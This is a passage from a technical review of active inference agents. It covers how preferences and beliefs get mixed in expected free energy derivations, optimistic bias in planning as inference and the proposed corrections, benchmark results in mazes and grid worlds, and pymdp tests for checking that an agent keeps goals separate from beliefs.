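Bayes' theorem guarantees this only if all four terms come from one joint distribution. Here the posterior is written with P and the other three terms with Q. For plan a, with the state "food near" and a smell as the observation, the right side is 0.9 / 0.74 = 1.216. The left side depends on which posterior P(s|o) stands for, and so does the score we get by putting that posterior into the split formula.

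| Source of the posterior | Belief in "food near" after a smell | Left side | Plan a's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast under plan a | 0.973 | 1.216 | 0.336 |
| The target | 0.984 | 1.230 | 0.347 |
| The model with prior D | 0.900 | 1.125 | 0.408 |

Only the forecast's own posterior makes the equation true and gives the risk over observations plus the ambiguity. The target's posterior gives the risk over states plus the ambiguity, and the posterior from D gives neither. A charitable reader can take Parr and Friston's P(s|o) to mean the forecast's posterior, which makes their final formula correct. But the joint P(o,s) at the start of the derivation then changes with the plan, so it can't be the agent's fixed generative model.

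Millidge and colleagues face the same difficulty when they treat a biased marginal with the ordinary posterior as equivalent to a biased prior with the ordinary likelihood. If both expressions described one joint distribution, it would have to keep both the ordinary posterior and the ordinary likelihood. With a noisy sensor like the forager's, this would be possible only if the bias were zero.

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* is more explicit. It writes the risk over states as the risk over observations plus the average divergence between the forecast's posterior and the posterior under the preferences. It assumes that this divergence is small, and recommends the substitution when the model is unknown or its set of states is still changing. The proof above, with the forecast in place of the prior, shows that the divergence is zero only if the plan's predicted states match the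 preferred ones. For the forager, the divergence is 0.012 for plan a, 0.190 for plan b and 0.934 for a plan certain to end far from food.

The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston makes only one of the two assumptions. In its derivation, as reproduced by Champion and colleagues, the likelihood is the same with and without preferences. The posterior under the preferences remains a separate term, so the preferences stay distinct from the beliefs. The derivation still restricts which observations the agent can prefer, as does Champion and colleagues' own version with an explicit target.

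### Agents with one kind of preference

Champion and colleagues write that standard implementations can still plan without trouble using preferences over either observations or states, each with its own formula. Problems arise when a designer uses both kinds of preferences together or assumes that results from one formula apply to the other.

The counterexample still works as an agent. With preferences of (0.8, 0.2) over observations and the 60% sensor, a plan certain to reach the first state has a risk of 0.105 and an ambiguity of 0.673, for a score of 0.778. A plan certain to reach the second state scores 1.055. The agent favours the first plan, as its designer would want, although no plan could bring its risk to zero. An unreachable target can even be useful. The forager with a preference of 0.99 for smells takes the certain meal partly because a plan that delivers smells 90% of the time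 can no longer overshoot the target.

Torresan and colleagues avoid the issue in another way. Their agents move through a grid world and have preferences over states only. Because the agents observe their states directly, a preference over states is also a preference over observations, so there is nothing to reconcile.

### Checks for a modeller

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most laborious, and many agents need only the first.

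1. List the preference distributions that the program uses. If there is only one, and the score uses the matching risk term, the preferences need no compatibility check. Stop here unless a proof or a comparison relies on the other formula.
2. If the program needs both kinds, specify T(s) and compute T(o) = A T(s). This always gives a valid pair.
3. If T(o) has to come first, use linear programming to look for non-negative state preferences that satisfy A T(s) = T(o). If there are none, change T(o) or give up the shared likelihood, along with the bound that depends on it. If there are several, choose one deliberately and store it.
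4. Find every place where the derivation or the code replaces the target's posterior with the model's. If the target also shares the model's likelihood, look at the zeros in A. Where non-zero entries connect all the states, the preferences have to equal the prior. Where the states fall into separate groups, the preferences can differ from the prior only in how much weight each group gets.
5. At each use of Bayes' theorem, label every factor as belonging to the model, the forecast or the target. If the labels differ, calculate both sides for one plan and one observation, as in the smell example.
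6. If the agent learns A, repeat the third check after each update, because preferences that were valid under the old likelihood may be invalid under the new one.

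## Planning by variational inference when preferences sit in the model

Preferences that pass every compatibility check can still distort an agent's predictions if the agent uses them to infer what will happen. An agent that scores its plans one at a time predicts each plan's outcomes before it considers the preferences. Another method multiplies the preferences into the generative model as extra factors, treats future actions as unknowns, and infers actions and outcomes together. The agent then either samples an action from the posterior, as in the example below, or takes the most probable one. Engineers like this method because it lets them use any approximate inference algorithm for planning. The drawback is optimistic inference, in which the agent reasons as if it had already observed its own success and so concludes that chance events will turn out well.

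### A gamble

Suppose an agent has two actions, equally probable at the outset. The risky action reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives a bad result. The safe action always gives a middling result. The preference weights are 0.90 for the goal, 0.09 for the middling result and 0.01 for the bad result. The agent sees the outcome directly.

| Action and outcome | Model's probability | Preference weight | Product |
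|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, goal | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Risky, bad | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Safe, middling | 1 | 0.09 | 0.090 |

The products sum to 0.278, and the risky action accounts for 0.188 of that, so an agent using ordinary inference picks it with probability 0.68. Given the risky action, the agent believes the action will succeed with probability 0.180 / 0.188 = 0.96, while the true probability is 0.2.

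Scoring actions by expected log preference under the true forecast reverses the choice. The risky action scores 0.2 ln 0.90 + 0.8 ln 0.01 = −3.705, and the safe one scores higher, at ln 0.09 = −2.408. Expected free energy, which is to be minimised, is also lower for the safe action, at 2.408 compared with 3.205 for the risky one.

The optimism comes from the free energy that the agent minimises. For one action, with s for the outcome and P̂ for the preference weights, it is

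F(u) = KL[Q(s|u) ‖ P(s|u)] − E_Q[ln P̂(s)].

The divergence is the penalty for departing from the model's prediction, and the other term is the penalty for the outcomes the agent expects. For the risky action, a truthful forecast has a divergence of 0 and an outcome penalty of 3.705. Forecasting success with probability 0.96 raises the divergence to 1.374 but lowers the outcome penalty to 0.297, for a total of 1.671, so minimising free energy selects the false forecast. Optimism lowers the total only for actions whose outcomes depend on chance, so the safe action, which has one possible outcome, stays at 2.408.

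If the weights were the rewards themselves, the agent should gamble, because the average weight is 0.188 for the risky action and 0.09 for the safe one. By the usual convention, however, a weight is the exponential of a reward, so the rewards are the log weights and gambling is a mistake. The belief of 0.96 is false under either interpretation.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach control as inference, and the standard reference is a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine. In the tutorial, each time step has an extra binary variable for whether the agent is acting optimally. The probability of "optimal" is proportional to the exponential of the reward, and the agent conditions on being optimal at every step. These variables serve the same purpose as the weights in the gamble.

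Millidge, Tschantz and co-authors compared this framework with active inference in 2020 and found that the main difference is how each encodes value. Control as inference leaves the model's own distributions alone and adds the optimality variables, whereas active inference biases the distributions themselves. The gamble shows that control as inference can still bias the forecast. Its model stores the correct probability, 0.2, separately from the preferences, but once the agent conditions on success, its belief depends only on the product of the two.

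Nuijten and colleagues equate uncorrected inference with KL control, in which an agent chooses new transition probabilities and incurs a penalty equal to their divergence from the uncontrolled ones. This makes sense if the agent can produce any transitions it chooses. In the gamble, however, the environment fixes the probability of success at 0.2, so the agent incurs a penalty of 1.374 for a success rate it can't achieve.

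According to *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024), the tutorial's inference methods are exact only when each action's outcome is certain, and Levine repairs one of them by forcing the transitions in Q to equal those in the model. The repaired method maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the actions random. In the gamble, it restores the costs of 3.705 and 2.408 and lowers the probability of the risky action to 0.21.

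### The planning correction

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, observe that the common kinds of inference all maximise the same expected log of the model's factors plus some entropy, and differ only in which entropies they include. Ordinary inference includes the entropy of both states and actions. With no entropy at all, inference returns the single most probable trajectory. Planning is a separate kind, which includes the entropy of each next state given the present state and action, but leaves out the entropy of the actions. For an agent that minimises free energy, this means adding

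Σ H[Q(u_t|s_{t−1})],

the uncertainty about each action given the state before it.

Without this term, an action scores higher if many of its continuations work. Suppose a sure route to the goal has ten possible continuations, only one of which reaches it, while a risky action works equally well with any of ten. Ordinary inference sums over the continuations, giving 10 × 0.188 = 1.88 for the risky action and 0.90 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.99 for the sure route. The corrected objective uses only the best continuation of each, so the sure route scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.188.

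*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* tests this in a maze where a direct route reached the goal half the time and a longer detour always did. Given a perfect model of the maze, the planner with the correction took the detour and succeeded in all 300 episodes, while the planner without the correction took the direct route and succeeded in 146.

In that maze both routes led to the same prize. When the risky action offers a better prize than the safe one, the correction alone is not enough. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that their objective finds the policy with the highest value of

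(1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)],

where R is the total reward and λ sets the attitude to risk. Any positive λ makes the agent risk-seeking. As λ approaches zero, the objective becomes expected reward under the model's own transitions. The standard variational form has λ = 1. Taking R to be the log weight, the risky action in the gamble has these values:

| λ | Utility of the risky action (safe: −2.408) | Believed chance of success | Choice |
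|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.671 | 0.96 | Risky |
| 0.5 | −2.621 | 0.70 | Safe |
| 0.1 | −3.529 | 0.28 | Safe |
| Approaching 0 | −3.705 | 0.20 | Safe |

At λ = 1 the correction makes the gamble worse, because the agent takes the risky action with probability 1 instead of 0.68. The choice changes at λ ≈ 0.59, and the belief becomes accurate only in the limit.

Later work tends to omit this condition. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes the correction as turning inference into maximising expected reward, and Nuijten and colleagues describe it as a penalty on plans that rely on lucky outcomes. Both descriptions hold when λ approaches zero or when the outcomes of actions are deterministic. But the objectives in these papers have λ = 1, which lets the divergence between the transitions in Q and those in the model vary. Nuijten and colleagues treat it as a constant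 in their main formula, although their appendix lists its terms.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested their method, value belief propagation, on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. Although approximate, it beat even exact versions of the other kinds of inference when the dynamics were very random. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, an exact search for the most probable trajectory worked better. With λ close to zero, value belief propagation also roughly matched the best competing method in each of six domains from a 2011 planning competition.

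### Epistemic priors

Neither ordinary inference nor the planning correction gives an agent a reason to look for information about things it doesn't know. Bert de Vries, Wouter Nuijten and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology add one by multiplying further factors, which they call epistemic priors, into the model. They published a first version in 2025 and a revised one in 2026. Write θ for unknown parameters, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward, and W for the epistemic priors. The revised version has three:

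W(u) ∝ exp(H[Q(s|u)])

W(s) ∝ exp(−E_Q[H[Q(o|s,θ)]])

W(o,s) ∝ exp(KL[Q(θ|o,s) ‖ Q(θ|s)])

The first favours plans that leave many outcomes open, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that give the agent information about θ. All three depend on the belief Q, which the agent is still computing.

With these factors in the model, the variational free energy becomes

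F[Q] = E_Q[G(u)] + E_Q[ln(Q(o,s,u,θ) / P(o,s,u,θ))] + constant,

which is the average expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term. The complexity measures how far Q departs from the ordinary model's predictions. The most probable plan is the one with the lowest sum of expected free energy and complexity, after allowing for any prior leaning towards particular plans.

The G(u) in this formula comes from Q rather than the model's own forecast, so the objective has the same optimistic bias as Parr and Friston's generalised free energy. In the gamble, the risky action's objective is lowest at a believed success rate of 0.83, where the risk is 0.426 and the complexity is 0.906. Their total, 1.332, is lower than the safe action's 2.408, so the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.75. The agent's forecast is less inflated than under ordinary inference, but the agent gambles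 more often because W(u) rewards the risky action for having an uncertain outcome.

Preferences over observations also distort the agent's model of its sensor. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* proves that the sensor model in Q is proportional to the true likelihood times the preferences, which leaves the likelihood unchanged if the preferences are uniform. With preferences of (0.8, 0.2), the forager would judge its sensor to be more reliable near food, where it wants to be. It would calculate an ambiguity of 0.124 there and 0.617 far from food, although the true value is 0.325 in both places.

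### Using both corrections

Nuijten and colleagues show that the epistemic priors are equivalent to extra entropy terms, like the planning correction. They then argue that proper planning with expected free energy needs both, and minimise

F[Q] + Σ (2H[Q(o_t|s_t,θ)] − H[Q(s_t|s_{t−1},u_t)] − H[Q(o_t|s_t)]) + Σ H[Q(u_t|s_{t−1})].

Here F[Q] is the free energy of the model with preferences but without epistemic priors. The first sum replaces the epistemic priors, and the second is the planning correction. One of the two copies of H[Q(o_t|s_t,θ)] penalises ambiguity, and the other combines with −H[Q(o_t|s_t)] to reward novelty, which is the expected information gain about θ. Without the planning correction, the agent's objective would include expected free energy, but the agent would still favour actions with many workable continuations.

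The scheme holds the agent's belief about θ fixed during planning so that preferences cannot influence it. Only real observations change this belief. Otherwise, an agent in a maze could plan to go left, imagine finding the reward there, and conclude that the reward was on the left.

Beliefs about chance outcomes are not protected in this way. With both corrections, the agent in the gamble always takes the risky action and believes it will succeed with probability 0.83. Weakening the preferences makes the forecast accurate again when the planning correction is used alone. With both corrections, however, the reward for uncertain outcomes stays at full strength, so the believed chance of success approaches 0.33 instead of the true 0.20.

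### Fixing the forecast to the model

Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, also from Eindhoven, restricts Q instead of adding factors to the model. While the agent plans, its beliefs about the current state and the parameters must equal those it already holds, and its transitions and likelihood must equal the model's. Only the probabilities of the plans can vary. The free energy then shrinks to

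KL[Q(u) ‖ P(u)] − E_Q[ln T(o)].

This restriction extends Levine's repair to the whole forecast, and it removes every incentive to seek information.

Kouw restores that incentive with a constraint. The average information that future observations carry about states and parameters must be at least the entropy of the preference distribution. (Kouw prefers a constraint to a prior because desired outcomes are not, in his view, prior knowledge.) The solution is

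Q(u) ∝ P(u) exp(E_Q[ln T(o)] + γ I(u)),

where I(u) is the information expected under plan u and γ is the weight needed to satisfy the constraint. If the agent would gather enough information anyway, γ is zero. If it wouldn't, γ rises until the constraint holds. If no plan can supply enough, γ would rise forever, so Kouw caps it at 1,000. A γ of exactly 1 gives the same plan probabilities as expected free energy.

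The forecast stays accurate for every value of γ, so the agent always believes the gamble has a 0.20 chance of success. But γ does affect which action it chooses. The preferences have an entropy of 0.358. The safe action provides no information, since the agent already knows its result, while the risky action provides 0.500. To satisfy the constraint, the agent has to gamble with probability 0.71, which requires a γ of about 4.4. It gambles this often, despite knowing that it will probably lose, because it can only get the required information by observing the gamble's outcome.

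With this constraint, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for information, but how much the agent has to learn then depends on how vague its preferences are. A nearly indifferent agent has to learn much more than one with sharp preferences.

| Objective | Probability of the risky action | Believed chance of success (true: 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Planning correction, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
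| Planning correction, λ approaching 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Epistemic priors | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Both corrections | 1 | 0.83 |
| Forecast fixed, no information term | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Forecast fixed, γ = 1 (expected free energy) | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Forecast fixed, Kouw's constraint | 0.71 | 0.20 |

### Do the epistemic priors justify expected free energy?

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* presents its result as bringing planning under the same principle as perception and learning. It also says that its priors do not encode intuitive prior preferences, and that their purpose is to make the free energy split into expected free energy plus complexity. The argument therefore starts from expected free energy and works back to the priors.

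A designer could do the same for any score X, because multiplying the model by exp(−X(u)) puts the average of X into the free energy. Reversing the sign in the exponent of W(o,s), for example, would produce an agent that avoids learning but still minimises variational free energy. The result proves that expected free energy fits into a variational objective, but it gives no reason to choose expected free energy over another score. It also doesn't answer the objection that expected free energy is not the free energy of the future.

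The dependence on Q weakens the case further. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins, which is what makes variational free energy an upper bound on surprise under a particular model. When the priors change with every candidate belief, there is no particular model whose surprise is being bounded. The "constant" in the decomposition includes the normalisers of the priors, which are the same for every plan but also change with Q. The decomposition is exact only if the priors stay unnormalised, in which case they aren't probability distributions.

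The priors aren't unique either. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) proves that a single prior over states and parameters could replace two of the original ones without changing the objective. Its version of the correction contains H[Q(o_t|s_t,θ)] once and has no separate reward for novelty, while the 2026 version contains that term twice and subtracts H[Q(o_t|s_t)]. If the priors expressed what an agent believes before planning, it would be hard to explain why two different sets describe the same agent, or why the priors changed when the objective was refined.

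The advantages of the variational form are mainly practical. Inferring states and actions jointly gives the agent a policy, so it can plan how to react to whatever happens. If Q is split by time step, the size of the problem grows linearly with the planning horizon instead of exponentially. Even for a five-location maze and four steps, a table of all joint possibilities needs 180,256 numbers. But convergence is harder to guarantee. In Nuijten and colleagues' scheme, the entropy terms have opposite signs, so the usual guarantees for message passing don't apply, and they had to adjust a damping parameter for each environment.

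### Tests in mazes and in DoorKey

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* compares three objectives: ordinary inference with preferences in the model, the same inference with the planning correction, and the same inference with the epistemic priors but no planning correction. The comparison measures only behaviour, so a high success rate doesn't show that an agent's forecasts were accurate. An agent can choose well even with an inflated forecast.

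In the T-maze, as in Parr and Friston's version, a cue shows which of two arms holds the reward, and moves always succeed. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always read the cue first and always found the reward. The other two agents never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. Standard planning with expected free energy also scored 100%, so this maze shows that the priors work but not that they improve on the older method.

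The Reactivity Maze adds chance through a knob that controls how reliably the agent's moves work. When a move fails, the agent falls into a safe place that it can't leave, where the reward is 0.33. With the knob at its most reliable setting, the reward is 1 for finishing in the right location and −1 for finishing in a wrong one. A cue identifies the right location but then returns the agent to a random spot, so the agent has to adapt its next move to where it lands.

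The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in all 200 episodes, and sophisticated inference succeeded in 94%. Standard expected free energy planning succeeded in 61%. It evaluates fixed action sequences, which can't include a reaction to the cue.

Ordinary inference took the safe option every time and earned 0.33, while the agent with the planning correction passed it up in 36% of episodes and earned only 0.18. This may be because the corrected objective at λ = 1 favours the gamble, an even bet between 1 and −1. With weights equal to exp(reward), the bet has an average weight of 1.54 and the safe option has a weight of 1.39, even though the bet's average reward is zero. Ordinary inference favours actions with many workable continuations, and it probably stayed safe because every continuation from the safe place has the same result.

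DoorKey is a standard benchmark in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. In this version, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it.

| Task | Ordinary inference | With planning correction | With epistemic priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, success | 48% | 52% | 100% |
| Reactivity Maze, success | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Reactivity Maze, mean reward | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
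| DoorKey, success | 4% | 89% | 89% |

The epistemic priors gave no advantage over the planning correction in DoorKey, and the agent that had them took about three steps longer on average. The agent discovers the key and door just by moving around, so it has little need for a separate incentive to explore. The results show that ordinary inference was inadequate in this task and that either the planning correction or the epistemic priors fixed it. The agent with epistemic priors reached 89% without the correction, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the correction is necessary.

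### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues used three tasks in which information is valuable for different reasons. In Frozen Lake, the agent has noisy sensors for holes in the ice, and a scan makes all its later readings nearly perfect. In RockSample, it can check the quality of three rocks before deciding which to sample, but each check gives only one noisy reading. In Wumpus World, a scan makes the signs of nearby pits and a monster clearer for one step, and the agent has to combine readings from several places to locate these hazards.

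They ran 1,000 episodes per method. The "transition term" in the table is −H[Q(s_t|s_{t−1},u_t)]. The "alternating method" is an earlier algorithm from the same group. It recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and has no prior for novelty.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
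| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and transition term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Alternating method | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Both corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The alternating method does well in Frozen Lake because a scan permanently changes the sensors, so the ambiguity term is enough to make scanning worthwhile. In RockSample, the only benefit of a check is what it reveals about the rock. Every agent without the novelty term walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1, while the agent with both corrections collected 98.7% of the good rocks.

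These results are strong evidence for the epistemic terms but weaker evidence about whether an agent needs both corrections. Every method except ordinary inference includes the planning correction, so no agent had the epistemic terms without it. Adding the planning correction to ordinary inference made little difference in any of the three tasks. The claim that both are necessary rests mostly on the proof.

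The novelty term also mattered when the agent had to learn how its actions work. In a version of the maze with the detour, the agent started without knowing where the doors on the detour led. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* reports that the agent with the full objective took the detour from the first episode and reached the goal in all 300. The agent with only the planning correction never opened a door. It took the risky direct route every time and reached the goal in about 146 of the 300 episodes, as it would have without learning.

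### Kouw's three tasks

Kouw compared the constrained agent with standard expected free energy planning and with Q-MDP, a method that assumes all uncertainty will disappear on its own and therefore never acts to gain information. Each task had 200 trials.

In a T-maze, the constrained and standard agents behaved identically, going to the cue and then to the rewarding arm. Q-MDP reached that arm in 82% of trials. Kouw also set γ to 1 and confirmed that the plan probabilities matched those from expected free energy to within rounding error.

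In the second task, the cue was at the end of a dead-end corridor, several steps away from two possible goals. The constrained agent always visited the cue and reached the rewarding goal in 84% of trials. The agent using standard expected free energy never visited the cue and succeeded in 45% of trials, and the Q-MDP agent succeeded in 37%.

Much of the gap between the first two comes from settings. No plan could provide as much information as the constraint required, so γ stayed at its cap and the agent weighted information 1,000 times as heavily as expected free energy does. The preferences also assigned "no reward yet" and "loss" the same probability, 0.001 each, so waiting was as bad as losing and a blind guess carried no extra penalty. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the standard agent visited the cue in all 200 trials and reached the rewarding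 goal in 199. In a separate test, Kouw based the constraint on the reward preferences alone and varied how much information it required. The weight γ then rose from zero, passed through 1 and reached the cap only when no plan could provide the required information.

The third task placed two sources of information in opposite directions, and the agent had time for only one in each trial. A cue showed which goal was rewarding in that trial, and a gate always led to the same unknown place. The constrained agent tested the gate in each of the first 29 trials, guessed at the goal, and was right 34% of the time. By then it had learned enough about the gate that the cue offered more information, and it visited the cue and found the reward in every later trial. When Kouw erased what the agent had learned after each trial, it kept testing the gate indefinitely. An agent using standard expected free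 energy with a novelty term switched sooner, last testing the gate in trial 15. It was right in 95.5% of all trials, compared with 90.5% for the constrained agent.

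## Changing preferences and beliefs separately in a working agent

If an agent keeps its distributions in separate arrays, a programmer can test whether its beliefs and forecasts depend on its goals by changing one array and checking what else changes. The Python library pymdp suits this test because it has a separate function for each step between a reading and a choice of plan. The function names here come from version 1.0.0. According to pymdp's *Release Notes*, that version is built on JAX, a system for fast numerical computing, and the older code is still available as `pymdp.legacy`.

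### Changing only the preferences

The test replays a saved history because an agent with new preferences would otherwise choose different actions, receive different readings and form different beliefs, even if its perception was sound.

1. Switch off learning, run the agent once, and save its readings and actions.
2. Copy the agent and change only C, for example by reversing the preferences. Adding the same number to every entry is useless, because C holds relative log-probabilities and the preferences would stay the same.
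3. Give both agents the saved readings in order, using `infer_states`. After each reading, pass the saved action to `update_empirical_prior`, which computes the prior for the next reading.
4. For a fixed list of plans, predict the states with `compute_expected_state` and the readings with `compute_expected_obs`.
5. Compare the two agents' beliefs and forecasts, and then the plan scores from `infer_policies`.

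The library's `rollout()` function won't work for the replay because it lets the agent choose its own actions. A programmer also can't overwrite C in place, so pymdp's *NumPy/legacy to JAX Migration*, a guide for users of the older version, recommends making a modified copy with the `tree_at` function.

The beliefs and forecasts should match exactly. In pymdp, the function that infers states takes the likelihood, transitions, readings, past actions and prior, but not C. The forecasts depend on A and B, and C enters only when pymdp scores the predicted readings. C is also absent from the joint distribution in the library's current guide to generative models, although Heins and colleagues described goals as part of the model in 2022. The plan scores should change. If they don't, C is probably not connected to the planner, and the matching beliefs are not evidence that the agent keeps preferences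 and beliefs separate.

Suppose the forager reads "none", stays put, reads "smell", follows plan a and reads "none" again. The table shows its belief in "food near" after each reading. The last two columns are for an agent that misreads its sensor because it uses its preferences as the prior at every step.

| Reading | Separate arrays, any preferences | Preferences as prior, wants smells (0.8, 0.2) | Preferences as prior, avoids smells (0.2, 0.8) |
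|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Smell | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| None, after plan a | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

When the test fails, the pattern of the changes usually identifies the formulation.

| What changes with C | Likely formulation | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief after every reading | A biased state prior at each step | The difference does not shrink as readings accumulate |
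| Mainly the first few beliefs | A biased state prior in place of D | The difference fades with more readings |
| The current belief, but only when the agent plans ahead | Joint inference of the present and preferred future readings | The difference disappears when the agent infers the present without any future steps |
| The forecast for a fixed plan | Generalised free energy, or planning by inference without a fixed forecast | The difference is zero for plans with certain outcomes |
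| The predicted readings in a given state | A joint model or inferred sensor model that includes the preferences | The likelihood in use differs from A |

Some inference methods keep separate state beliefs for each plan, and the programmer has to compare those plan by plan, not as an average.

### Changing only the model

The opposite test is to hold C fixed and change A, B or D, one at a time. Beliefs, forecasts and scores may change, but preferences should not. To check this, the programmer should compare the preference distribution used to score plans before and after each change. Comparing C alone is not enough, because some agents compute their working preferences from other arrays.

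If that distribution changes with D, the agent is using one array as both its prior over states and its preferences. If it changes with A, the program may be using the likelihood to convert state preferences into observation preferences. This is fine if the designer meant to specify state preferences, but then the test should hold those preferences fixed.

Changing B can also change an array called I, which pymdp uses in an optional planning method called inductive planning. The designer lists the desired states in an array called H, and the library works backwards through B to mark in I the states from which the agent can still reach a desired one. Suppose food lies at the end of a row of three spots, and the agent can move one spot at a time towards it. While B gives both steps a high probability, I marks all three spots as able to reach the food within two steps. If the agent learns that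 the last step usually fails, and the step's probability in B drops below a threshold, I marks only the food's own spot. The agent still has the same goal because H hasn't changed, but I has changed because it is partly a belief about what is possible.

The programmer should repeat the comparison with learning switched on. In pymdp, `infer_parameters` updates A and B but not C, so C should stay the same after any amount of experience. When inductive planning is on, the method also rebuilds I.

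### Preferences computed from the world model

Some agents fail the second test by design. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that stores its world model as a graph. Each node represents a belief state and is tied to one observation. Several nodes can share an observation, which lets the agent distinguish places that look alike. The agent strengthens the links that lead to correct predictions.

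The agent starts in a wandering phase, where it has no task and explores to improve its model. Its preference distribution in this phase is the model's forecast averaged over the actions the agent might take. The expected free energy of an action is then the divergence between the forecast for that action and the average forecast.

For the forager, with plans a and b equally likely, the average forecast is (0.65, 0.35) for food near and far. Leaving the sensor aside, plan a has an expected free energy of 0.054 and plan b has 0.047. An ordinary active inference agent would favour plan b, whose result is closer to the average and less informative. Pazem and colleagues point out that such an agent would stay where nothing surprises it, so they reverse the sign, making actions with higher expected free energy more probable. The wandering agent therefore seeks outcomes that differ from its "preferences".

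These preferences change whenever the model does. If the forager learned that plan b leads to food with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, its preference for being near food would drop from 0.65 to 0.5, even though nobody had changed its goals. This does little harm while the agent is wandering and has no task, but reading the distribution as a description of the agent's purpose would be a mistake.

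After the agent has wandered, the designer gives a target observation a high preference, which doesn't depend on the model. The agent adds look-ahead preferences over belief states, which it computes from its model. Each state that can lead to the target gets part of the target's value, and states farther away get less. Like the array I in pymdp, these preferences combine a goal with beliefs about how to reach it. If the model contains a false link, the agent could come to prefer a dead end, and correcting the link would fix the preference.

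### Preferences learned from experience

Preferences can also come from a record of what the agent has observed. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) trained a neural world model, froze it, and then let the agent learn preferences over hidden states or over rewards, which it treated as ordinary observations. The agent started with a count of 1 for every category, meaning no preference, and after each episode it increased the counts of the categories it had encountered. Its preferences were the normalised counts, with some random variation when it planned.

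Suppose a forager with a learning rate of 1 spends one step near food and nine steps away from it. Its counts become 2 and 10, and its preference for being near food falls to 0.17. It then has a reason to stay away, and staying away further increases the count for being away.

Sajid and colleagues tested the method in FrozenLake, a grid of ice, holes and goals, after removing the reward signal. When the map never changed, agents with learned state preferences settled in a small part of it. They varied their paths most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they came to prefer two states and went straight to one or the other. Agents with learned reward preferences mostly came to favour neutral tiles, which covered much of the map.

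In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. Agents that started beside a wall stayed there. The walls were common and easy to predict, so the agents quickly built up counts for them.

In that work, the array D defined both the prior over states and the state preferences. The frozen network inferred the states, so changes to D affected only planning. If an agent also used D as its prior for perception, the learned preferences would distort its beliefs. Even with separate arrays for the prior and the preferences, the goal would still depend on what the agent happened to observe.

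This may be a reasonable model of how animals form habits, including bad ones (Sajid and colleagues mention kleptomania), but it is a poor way to assign a task. They acknowledge that a designer who uses it gives up control over the agent's behaviour, and they advise against it for autonomous vehicles unless someone supervises the learning of precise preferences. A programmer can detect this drift in preferences by comparing them before and after each episode.

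### Goals decide what the agent learns

An agent can pass both tests and still have a world model shaped by its goals, because its preferences influence its actions, which determine the data it learns from. Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley called such models "action-oriented" in 2020. They may be accurate in the situations the agent encounters while pursuing its goals and poor elsewhere.

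To separate this effect from biased inference, the programmer can turn learning on and give the same saved history to two agents with different preferences. The agents should learn the same A and B. If they do, but learn different models when they choose their own actions, the difference comes from the data they collected.

Torresan and colleagues studied this effect in a 3 × 3 grid without obstacles. Agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right one, which takes four moves. They observed their location directly but had to learn what their four actions did. They also had no record of their past actions, so they had to infer which plan they had followed. Each agent considered 256 plans of four moves, of which six led to the goal.

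Torresan and colleagues varied the agents' preferences in two ways. Goals were either hard, with the preference placed on a single square, or soft, with it spread out according to distance from the target. With goal shaping, the agent had a different preference distribution for each time step, and these distributions marked out a path. Without shaping, the final goal applied at every step. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

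| Preferences | Success | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on | One path, which they kept using |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Mostly one path |
| Soft, unshaped | A sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes | All six paths |
| Hard, unshaped | A milder drop near episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes | All six paths |

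Unshaped agents with soft goals were at the goal 15% of the time, compared with 14.2% for those with hard goals. Each episode had five steps, including the start, and an agent could be at the goal for at most one of them, so these figures correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is weak evidence that soft goals are better.

Torresan and colleagues measured learning by adding up the divergences between the learned and true transition probabilities for each action. The unshaped agents learned more of the environment's transitions, while the agents with hard, shaped goals learned the least beyond what their path required. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but did not test this.

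The drop near episode 50 occurs because risk can be lower for a vague forecast than for a confident one that puts the agent on a square it doesn't prefer. When the agent has rarely tried a plan, it doesn't know where the plan leads, so its forecast is spread over many squares.

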